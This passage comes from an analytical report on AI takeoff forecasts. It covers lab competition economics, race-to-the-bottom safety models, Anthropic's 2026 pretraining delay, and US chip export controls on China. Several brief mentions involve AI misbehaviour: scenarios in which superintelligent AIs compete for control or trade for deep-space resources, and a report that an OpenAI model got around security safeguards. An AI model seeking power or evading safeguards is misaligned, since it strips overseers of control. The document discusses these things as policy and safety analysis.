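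A commenter on Kokotajlo's review argued for a fixed delay, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which may speed up much less than AI research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter, though he was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect he had overlooked. Distillation could shorten the delay for released models, but not for one the leader keeps private, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

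The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a company that hoarded its innovations would fall behind those that sold theirs. Companies trade for chips, tools and private know-how that belong to others, and a company that hoarded would have less to trade. One answer is that a company can sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies do roughly this now, although selling access to a model also exposes it to distillation. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might not need to fight its government if it could gain control of it through lobbying and other political means.

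### A closer race than the authors expected

Lifland now thinks several companies are likely to be close together. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the group began writing in early 2024, and the simplest prediction was that one company would stay ahead. The race looked tighter by the time they were ready to publish, but they kept the single dominant company because changing that would have affected the whole story.

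He also thinks they could have predicted this. OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using much more compute than its competitors, so they should have expected a close race once compute was likely to be spread among several companies. This agrees with the equation at an r of 1.2, where a modest advantage in chips can make up for a large deficit in software. At an r of 4, the value implied by the forecast he and Kokotajlo made in 2025, a head start would have been much harder to overcome.

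Besides different dates, Lifland expects companies in a close race to hold back their best models for less time than OpenBrain, whose internal systems were often at least a few months ahead of what the public could see. Faster release would give rivals more to learn from and keep the race close. He also expects less trust between companies, which would be racing one another as well as China, and more varied goals among the most advanced AI systems.

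Steven Veld, whom Lifland mentored, has written a scenario with several leading AI systems, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* Having several systems allows for alliances and conflicts that a story about one company leaves out. *AI 2027* has a small version of this between the American and Chinese systems. In one of its two endings, according to the AI Futures Project's summary, China's superintelligent AI is less capable and has less compute than America's, and it accepts resources in deep space in return for its cooperation.

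Lifland considers concentration of power at least a bit less likely if several companies have similar software, because they could check one another. But he adds that if a government favours one company, relies on its AI all the time and mostly does what its chief executive wants, that company could probably crush its competitors even if their models were nearly as good.

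## The spending race and Anthropic's 2026 delay

The close race that Lifland now expects may change how much companies spend on chips and how willing they are to slow down. Takeoff models rarely calculate either, and usually assume that investment follows a trend or that an ideal planner chooses it.

### Spending since 2023

Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta reported combined capital spending of about $150 billion in 2023, $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025, a rise of about 65% a year. In early 2026 they announced plans to spend roughly $650 billion that year. Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that worldwide spending on AI compute was near $1 trillion a year.

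Executives have given two kinds of reasons for the spending. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that investing too little was a far greater risk than investing too much. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was a bigger risk. Microsoft and Amazon stressed that customers wanted more computing power than the two companies could supply.

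Fear of rivals is hard to tell from ordinary demand, because both lead a company to buy more chips. When DeepSeek's R1 showed in January 2025 that a strong model could be trained with little compute, the big American companies did not cut their budgets. They may have feared falling behind or expected cheaper AI to attract more customers. OpenAI uses about half its compute for research, but that is not clear evidence of fear either, because a developer without rivals would also do research.

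Google is a more telling example, because a competitor's product clearly made it move faster. Its researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and by 2021 it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA. But it opened a chatbot to the public only in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lost search revenue was not its only reason to wait, since it had also worried about errors and its reputation.

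### What a better product is worth to a monopolist

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason to expect such delays. A monopolist gains less than a newcomer from improving a product, because the improvement partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns.

Suppose customers buy 100 − p units of a product at a price of p dollars, and an invention cuts the cost of a unit from $60 to $40. In a competitive industry the price is $60. The inventor can sell 40 units at just under that price and make $800. A monopolist already sells 20 units at $80 and makes $400. With the invention it would sell 30 units at $70 and make $900, so it gains only $500. A planner that sells at cost and counts the benefit to customers gains $1,000.

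Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that the monopolist's calculation changes if a newcomer will get the invention if the monopolist doesn't. The newcomer would undercut the monopolist and take all its customers, so the monopolist's choice is between making $900 and making nothing.

| Who decides whether to pay for the invention | Most it would pay |
|---|---|
| A planner that counts customers' benefits | $1,000 |
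| A monopolist that would otherwise lose its market to a newcomer | $900 |
| A newcomer in a competitive industry | $800 |
| A monopolist with no possible rivals | $500 |

Whether rivals invest more than a single developer therefore depends on the kind of single developer the modeller assumes. In this example, rivals invest more than a secure monopolist would but less than a planner would.

Joseph Schumpeter made the main opposing argument in 1942. He thought large companies with market power were better at innovation, because their profits pay for research and the hope of future profits gives them a reason to do it. AI partly fits this description. Google and Meta pay for chips from advertising profits, while Anthropic and OpenAI have relied heavily on investors who expect large profits later. If competition were certain to remove those profits, investors would provide less money.

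Arrow's effect should also weaken as AI improves. If the invention cut the cost to $10 instead of $40, the newcomer would gain $2,025 and the monopolist $1,625. The monopolist's gain would then be 80% of the newcomer's, up from 63%. Profits from AI that can do most kinds of work would be large compared with the profits they replaced, so even a secure monopolist would have a strong reason to invest.

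### Close rivals and distant ones

Philippe Aghion and colleagues combined the two views in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). When companies have similar technology, more competition lowers the profit from staying level, so each tries harder to get ahead. When one company is far ahead, more competition lowers the profit a laggard could expect from catching up, so the laggard gives up sooner. Innovation should therefore rise and then fall as competition increases, forming an inverted U.

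They tested this on 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how small profit margins were. As competition increased, innovation followed an inverted U, peaking near the middle of the range. Because innovation can also change profit margins, they checked the result using government policy changes that affected competition independently of innovation, such as privatisation and the European single market.

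The pattern may not be universal. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship in American data, and suggested that companies within British industries had been closer to each other in technology than their American counterparts. Profit margins also measure something different from the number of developers, and patents are a poor measure of innovation in an industry that keeps much of its research secret.

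The mechanism is still useful for understanding AI. The leading American companies are so closely matched that an extra rival would probably make them spend more. A developer with a small fraction of their chips may instead stop competing at the frontier and rent out its data centres, as SpaceX has done with part of its capacity. Competition would then raise spending at the frontier while reducing the number of companies there.

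### Copying discoveries and taking customers

Competition both lowers and raises a company's return on research. Rivals copy its discoveries, which shortens the time it can profit from them. But while it is ahead, it can also win customers from those rivals, which a company without competitors can't do.

Suppose that an improvement adds v dollars a year to the industry's revenue and moves another b dollars a year from rivals to the company that finds it. It stays useful for Y years, but rivals copy it after T years. Ignoring what the company still earns after that, the returns are

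with rivals: (v + b) · T

without rivals: v · Y

The improvement is worth as much to the company as to a single developer when T = Y · v/(v + b). With v at $2 billion, b at $4 billion and Y at three years, this break-even lag is one year. If rivals need only six months to match the improvement, it is worth $3 billion to the company, half of what a single developer would earn from it. If they need 18 months, it is worth $9 billion. Fast diffusion therefore discourages research spending, while slow diffusion can make rivals spend more than a monopolist or a planner would.

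Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen measured both effects in a 2013 study of American companies from 1981 to 2001. Research by companies that used similar technology raised a company's productivity, while research by companies that sold to the same customers lowered its market value. The benefits from copying were larger overall than the losses from competition, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the company doing the research. That evidence suggests competing companies do too little research, although AI companies may compete harder for customers than the average company in the study.

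By contrast, a company that buys a year's supply of chips early keeps those chips from its rivals and can rent them out if its own models fail. Competition might therefore lead companies to overspend on chips and underspend on ideas that leak easily.

### What this means for a trend or a planner

A forecast that extrapolates from past spending already includes the effects of past competition, so it needs no adjustment for rivalry as long as the number of rivals and the distance between them stay about the same. It is less suitable for predicting what a merged project would spend. If fear of rivals caused part of the growth, that part could disappear after a merger.

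Spending by the four large companies grew more than twice as fast as the 25% a year that Davidson, in his Full Takeoff Model, thought chip factories could sustain. AI chip production probably had room to grow because it took factory capacity from other products, which cannot continue indefinitely. The 25% figure may still prove accurate once there is no more capacity to take.

Compute also grows more slowly than spending if buyers bid up prices. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At the usual price of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year, that money would rent 5.4 to 8.1 gigawatts for a year. At the $25 million to $50 million that Dylan Patel thinks the leading companies might have to pay, it would rent only 1.6 to 3.2 gigawatts.

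A model such as *GATE*, whose ideal planner does not fear rivals, needs separate corrections for research and for chip purchases. Even if racing doubles the world's supply of AI chips compared with what a single project would buy, it makes up for dividing them among five equal labs only if some ideas spread between the labs. Each lab then has two-fifths of the single project's supply and, working in isolation, runs at 0.4^0.6 = 0.58 times the project's pace, up from 0.38 in the worked example. The spillover at which the labs match the project falls from 0.41 to 0.18 if crowding occurs only within labs, and from 1 to 0.45 if it occurs across the field.

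### A race to skip precautions

Competition may affect speed by changing how cautious developers are, as well as how much they spend. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models n teams racing to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution, q, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. Its system is safe with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

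A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The "enmity" e is 1 if a team sees losing as no better than disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses

q = μ/(n · e), or 1 if that is smaller

The formula comes from balancing two effects. A little more precaution makes a team's victory safer, which matters only if the team wins, with probability 1/n. It also lowers the chance of winning at a rate of 1/μ, and losing reduces the team's payoff by e · q. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a precaution of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If e falls to 0.4, five teams choose 0.5, as two teams did when e was 1.

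When everyone's capability is known, the leader sets its level of precaution, q, at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. Any more precaution would tempt the second team to cut its own precautions and overtake. If full precautions take a year and the leader is three months ahead, it spends three months on them when e is 1 and six months when e is 0.5.

The teams do not choose how much to spend, so the model doesn't explain investment. Its probabilities depend on simple assumptions and shouldn't be taken as forecasts. But the model does show a tension in single-company forecasts, because a team with no rivals would lose nothing by waiting and so would take every precaution. A takeoff model like Davidson and Houlden's, with one developer that never pauses, gives that developer a monopolist's resources but has it behave like a company in a tight race.

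AI companies describe their own position in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks worse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players who would all gain by slowing down together but each have a reason to carry on.

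### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run the models. ABC News reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

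Anthropic also made changes outside pretraining. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that, as an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models.

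The delay barely changes the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it adds a median of 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though he thinks the modelling slightly underestimates the effect. He says the effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its research and development.

A training run uses only part of a company's chips, so researchers can keep testing algorithms on the rest while the next run is delayed. The first stage of training Mythos used at most a seventh of Anthropic's power. The delayed run can start in January with whatever the researchers have found. The main loss is that Anthropic's researchers must work for six more weeks without the new model. If the model would have sped up their research by 6%, they lose 42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days of progress.

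The idle chips could offset that loss. If Anthropic normally uses 60% of its compute for research and training, and moves a seventh of its total compute from pretraining to experiments, compute for experiments rises by about 31%. With λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, research speeds up by about 8%, which gains three and a half days of progress over six weeks. Anthropic may instead use the chips for safety work or customers, which would bring no such gain.

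The staff moves could matter more than the delay. If the employees made up a tenth of the labour in Anthropic's capabilities research, the standard equation gives a slowdown of about 3%, or 11 days over a year. The actual share is unknown, and it matters less as AI systems do more of the work.

The median delay of 2 to 3 days holds only if dangerous capabilities come from later models. If the delayed model itself would have had them, they could arrive almost six weeks late. This possibility is harder to dismiss than a year ago. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, and forecasts that AI able to take over AI research entirely will probably arrive in 2027.

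### Holding back every model

A waiting period slows progress more than a single postponed training run because it applies to every new model. At each stage of takeoff, researchers have to use slightly older AI, which slows their work and delays the next model too.

Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as a legal requirement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence at 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. The delays aren't larger because research continues with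 the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back.

Cutting research inputs would slow progress more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In the standard equation, a cut from 64% to 15% slows research to (15/64)^0.6 = 0.42 times its former pace. A year's delay at that pace means the explosion would come after 21 months instead of about nine.

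### If the only developer stopped

In a model with a single developer, a complete six-week stop delays everything after it by 42 days. The delay may shrink afterwards if chip factories keep working during the stop. At the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the developer would have about 12% more chips than it would otherwise have had at the same level of software. Its research would run about 7% faster at first, recovering roughly two days in the first month.

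The gap between 42 days and Lifland's 2 to 3 days does not require any rivals. In a model of one company, research that continues inside it accounts for the whole difference. Rivals become important when asking when dangerous AI will first exist anywhere. If they learn nothing from Anthropic and don't change their plans,

delay to the first arrival = the smaller of Anthropic's own delay and its lead

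If a rival would have arrived first anyway, the delay is zero. The next table applies this rule to several measures, assuming only Anthropic takes them. The figures for waiting periods come from Gould and Bostock and are for superintelligence.

| Measure | Only one developer | Anthropic leads by 30 days | Anthropic leads by 90 days | A rival leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining waits six weeks, research continues | 2–3 days | 2–3 days | 2–3 days | 0 |
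| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | 37 days | 30 days | 37 days | 0 |
| All research stops for six weeks | 42 days | 30 days | 42 days | 0 |
| 60-day waiting period throughout takeoff | 126 days | 30 days | 90 days | 0 |

The single-developer assumption changes the answer by at most three days for the delay Anthropic chose, but can change it by months for a 60-day waiting period. Since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the full 126 days would probably require Anthropic's main rivals to wait as well.

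Spillovers make the leader's decision matter more than the table implies. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so a leader that stops also slows its rivals. With five equal labs, a spillover of 0.5 and no delay, if one lab stops all research for six weeks, each of the other four loses about seven days of progress when crowding occurs only within labs, and about four when it occurs across the field. The stop would then delay dangerous AI by several days even if a rival was going to reach it first, but by far less than the 42 days it would with a single developer.

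Rivals may also change their own plans. If a leader's pause brings its rivals level with it, the theory of Aghion and colleagues implies that they could all try harder, which would cancel some of the delay. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, which suggests that slowing down might relieve some of the pressure. The companies have shown some sign of slowing at similar times. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards, Lotz reports, and its leaders proposed limits on AI capabilities on the same day as Amodei's announcement. But OpenAI's delay came before Anthropic's and followed its own security failure, so it is not evidence that either company slowed because the other did.

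## Export controls and the split between American and Chinese compute

If American companies slowed down together, Chinese developers could keep going. How much ground they gained would depend partly on their compute, which the US government has tried to limit since 2022. A model that pools the world's chips leaves out these limits and treats a chip in Shanghai as though a company in San Francisco could use it.

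### From selling chips to renting them

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The limits depended on how fast a chip computed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, and DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 of them. BIS tightened the rules a year later to close such loopholes, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of an H100's computing speed but plenty of memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

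Policy on these weaker chips has reversed more than once. The US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, a much stronger chip. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours strict controls, says Nvidia made 250,000 H200s for China before reportedly moving production capacity to newer chips for American customers.

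Chinese companies can also use chips outside China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in any country. But in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the end of the Biden administration. Many exporters were then unsure which requirements remained. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, this left an opening for about a year, and it is unclear how many chips were exported because of it. BIS said in May 2026 that the 2023 requirement still applied, though data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

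None of this prevented Chinese companies from renting chips owned by others. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) describes Chinese firms as the dominant customers in Southeast Asia's rental market. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets these rentals by requiring suppliers to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

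An H100 counts as about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The chips that trained V3 would total 2.7 times the threshold. An operator cannot stay under it by spreading the work across linked sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. However, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This could weaken the rule, because a Chinese company that uses Nvidia chips at home to recommend videos could move that work to a rented data centre abroad and use the freed chips to train AI models.

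Other customers can still use the rented chips. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, reports that Asian data centres are offering their capacity to American companies. The price of renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newer chips, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule would therefore hardly change a forecast of the world's total compute, though it might greatly change a forecast for one Chinese company.

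### Where the chips are and who can use them

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 15%, mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, adds that China has about 18% of AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. In an earlier dataset of large systems, from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had 75% of total performance and China had 15%.

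Chinese companies own less compute than these figures imply. Epoch AI estimates that they owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and that their share had fallen over time. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which could raise the Chinese total by more than half. In a separate study, Epoch AI puts smuggling through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's compute and roughly what xAI had at the time.

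Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with chips being smuggled through Malaysia but does not prove it.

A rented chip is as good as an owned one for research and training. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts rented capacity along with smuggled chips, legal imports and domestic production. It estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14% of a world total of 20 million, with a range of 9 to 24%.

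| What the estimate counts | China's share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggled ones | Just over 5% |
| Chips in China | About 10% |
| Chips that Chinese companies can use anywhere | About 14% (9–24%) |

Rented compute is the most uncertain part, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount from American providers anywhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a limit based on what American AI labs leave unused, not a forecast of demand. ChinaTalk also tried working backwards from how much AI China uses, but the result depends heavily on the fraction of China's chips that are busy at any moment. The central estimate of that fraction is 20%, and changing it by one percentage point shifts the result by about 186,000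 H100-equivalents.

### AI 2027's forecast for China

Dean estimated that Chinese companies used about 14% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 and expected their share to be 13% at the end of 2027. In this forecast, 90% of China's share would go to one national effort to build advanced AI, giving that effort 12% of the world's compute.

The forecast for total use looks reasonable so far. Dean expected weak enforcement, plenty of smuggling, and heavy Chinese use of data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, and this is broadly what happened until the new rule. The ownership forecast is less accurate. Dean put China's four largest technology companies at 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2024, falling to 8% by 2027, whereas Epoch AI's figure for all Chinese companies in 2025 is a little over 5%.

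China has not united its compute. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, Dylan Patel's estimate of 200 megawatts for a large Chinese lab is about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 6 to 7% of the compute China can use and under 1% of the world's. If a single Chinese project had controlled all 2.8 million, it would have had 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. (Whether a government could bring this about is a question for the next section.)

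### Two isolated blocs

Suppose two blocs have 85% and 15% of the world's compute, each is united internally, and they share no discoveries. Under the s^λ rule from the worked example, with λ at 0.6, the larger bloc does research at 0.85^0.6 ≈ 0.91 times the pace of a pooled world project, and the smaller bloc at 0.15^0.6 ≈ 0.32 times that pace.

The next table uses the measured Chinese shares and assigns all remaining compute to the American bloc. This assumption is generous to the bloc, since some of that compute belongs to countries that might not cooperate.

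| China's share | American bloc's pace | Chinese bloc's pace | Time for the American bloc to make one year of pooled progress | Time for the Chinese bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (owned) | 0.97 | 0.17 | 1.03 years | 6.0 years |
| 10% (in China) | 0.94 | 0.25 | 1.07 years | 4.0 years |
| 14% (usable) | 0.91 | 0.31 | 1.09 years | 3.3 years |
| 24% (top of the range) | 0.85 | 0.42 | 1.18 years | 2.4 years |

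If China has 14% of the compute, the split delays the American bloc by only about a month for each year of pooled progress, but the Chinese bloc reaches the same point more than two years later. A forecast that pools the two blocs' compute is therefore nearly right about when the first bloc reaches a given level of AI, but gives very little information about when the second does.

The effects are unequal because the same number of chips is a small part of the American bloc's stock and a large part of China's. One percentage point of the world's compute is 1.2% of the American bloc's supply and 7% of China's. Moving it from China to the United States makes American research 0.7% faster and Chinese research about 4% slower. If China's share fell from 14% to 5%, research would speed up by 6% in the American bloc and slow down by 46% in the Chinese bloc.

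IFP calculates that, as long as chip production can't expand quickly, the United States loses more computing power than China gains for each H200 sold to China, because the same factories could make newer chips. Suppose the capacity used for 250,000 H200s could have produced twice as much compute for American companies. The American bloc would have given up 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough to speed up its research by less than 2%. China would have gained 250,000, enough to speed up its own by about 5%. Exporting the chips would narrow the gap in pace even though it would reduce the world's total compute.

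The American bloc's pace depends little on λ. If China has 14% of the compute, the American bloc's pace falls from 0.97 to 0.89 as λ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, while the Chinese bloc's pace falls from 0.67 to 0.21. Forecasting how far China would fall behind therefore requires a much better estimate of λ than anyone has.

How compute is divided within each bloc matters as much as how it is divided between them. If five equal American labs worked in isolation, each would have about 17% of the world's compute and run at 0.35 times the pooled pace. A united Chinese project with 14% would run at 0.31 times that pace, so the American advantage would shrink from a factor of three to 13%. If China's compute were also divided among five equal labs, each would run at only 0.12 times the pooled pace, and the American advantage would return to a factor of three.

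### How leaks change the gap

If the blocs learn from each other and crowding occurs across the field, each gains a fraction σ of the discoveries it would otherwise miss. Without leaks, the American bloc misses only 9% of what a pooled project would find and the Chinese bloc misses 69%, so leaks in both directions help China much more.

| Spillover (σ) | American bloc's pace | Chinese bloc's pace | How much slower the Chinese bloc gets if its share falls from 14% to 5% |
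|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 46% |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 11% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

Chip controls slow Chinese research much less when ideas leak. At a spillover of 0.5, taking away almost two-thirds of China's compute slows its research by only 11%. A government that wants a large lead would have to protect its companies' discoveries as well as restrict chips.

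However, leaked ideas do not provide the compute for a large training run. If both blocs use the same fraction of their chips for their largest run, the American run would use about six times as much compute as the Chinese run at a 14% Chinese share, and 19 times as much at 5%. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, China would be about nine months behind in the first case and 15 months in the second, even if it received every American discovery immediately.

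### What Moonshot expects to lose

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited by The Business Times. This is the company's private forecast, not a measured effect. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Moonshot has already given up a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

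If the interval depends mainly on how long a training run of a given size takes, it doubles when Moonshot loses half its compute. If it depends on the pace of Moonshot's own research, the loss must be larger to double it. At a λ of 0.6, the pace halves when compute falls to 0.5^(1/0.6), or 31%, of its former level. Ideas from other companies would partly offset the slowdown, so the loss might have to be larger still. By this reasoning, Moonshot relies on foreign data centres for at least half of its compute, and possibly more than two-thirds.

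China as a whole appears less dependent. If its share of compute fell from the 14% that its companies can use to the 10% located in the country, an isolated and united Chinese bloc would slow by 18%. The two percentages come from different studies with wide margins of error, so the 18% is only a rough estimate. The rule probably hurts young labs that rent most of their chips more than companies such as Alibaba, which owns data centres and designs chips. Controls on China may therefore concentrate Chinese AI in fewer companies, even without a government plan.

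Delays at another Chinese company show how hard it is to isolate the effect of chips. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but has not finished it. Sources told The Business Times that better American defences against distillation are partly to blame, and that the new restrictions on compute could push the release into 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and says a new design makes it as good as models about three or four times its size. If that is true, a shortage of compute may have encouraged a more efficient method, though Z.ai had reason to look for one anyway.

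### Do controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *US Export Controls on AI Chips Boost Domestic Innovation in China* makes this case, and some evidence supports it. Epoch AI compared the best chips on each side and found that Western chips were about ten times as powerful as Chinese ones in 2018, but that Nvidia's B200 was only about three times as powerful as Huawei's Ascend 910C.

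Chinese demand for domestic chips also seems strong. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when they could get a licence. The government's target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops, backed by a planned investment of $532 billion over five years. If the target counts 16-bit operations, it equals roughly 10 million H100-equivalents, which is 3.5 times what China could use at the end of 2025 and half of what the whole world had then.

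Supporters of export controls reply that Chinese companies cannot make enough chips, whatever the demand. IFP attributes this to separate American and allied controls on chipmaking machines. It also argues that China would guarantee customers for Huawei even if Nvidia could sell freely, so allowing sales would do little to slow China's chip industry. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A Huawei AI data centre in Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

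These findings are compatible, because one side's evidence is mostly about the quality of individual chips and the demand for them in China, while the other's is about quantity. Quantity matters more for takeoff, since a developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, with extra power and engineering work, but only if the additional chips can be manufactured. Extra demand does not help Huawei much in the short run if it already sells everything it can make, but over a longer period, guaranteed sales could pay for the machines and memory that China lacks.

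The November rule could also push in both directions. It tightens checks on foreign factories that make advanced chips for Chinese designers, and Radar Digital reports that TSMC and Samsung have suspended supplies. Chinese designers who relied on those factories have fewer chips for now but a stronger reason to use Chinese factories later.

China's share of the world's compute has fallen, but how much export controls contributed is uncertain, because nobody can observe how much compute China would have had without them. American companies have increased their spending so quickly that China could buy many more chips each year and still lose share. Chinese developers also have less money to spend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times as much from AI as the top six Chinese developers do, so the Chinese developers would probably have bought far fewer chips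 than American ones even without controls.

The effect of export controls may depend on when takeoff happens. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s will come too late to affect takeoff, and the controls will mainly leave China with less compute. If takeoff comes a decade later, the controls may have helped create a supply of chips that the United States cannot cut off.

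## One national or joint project

The calculations for two blocs treated each bloc as one developer, but neither the United States nor China has combined its AI companies. If a government did so, single-developer models would fit reality much better, because one organisation would control the chips and its researchers could use every discovery made by the companies it replaced. Several proposals borrow the name of the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the atomic bomb, but most fall far short of combining all of a country's AI companies.

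### Proposals since 2024

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission, which advises Congress, wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted AI equipment to have a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill a project's orders before anyone else's.

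These measures would fund the companies without merging them. The government could still concentrate compute quickly by reserving priority orders for one company, because new chips make up much of the world's supply. When the world's compute grows 2.6 times in a year, as it recently has, chips sold that year make up 62% of the year-end total.

Others expected or wanted closer government control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in "The Project," section IV of *Situational Awareness*, that a government AGI project would take shape around 2026 or 2027. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for such a project on security grounds, saying that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab.

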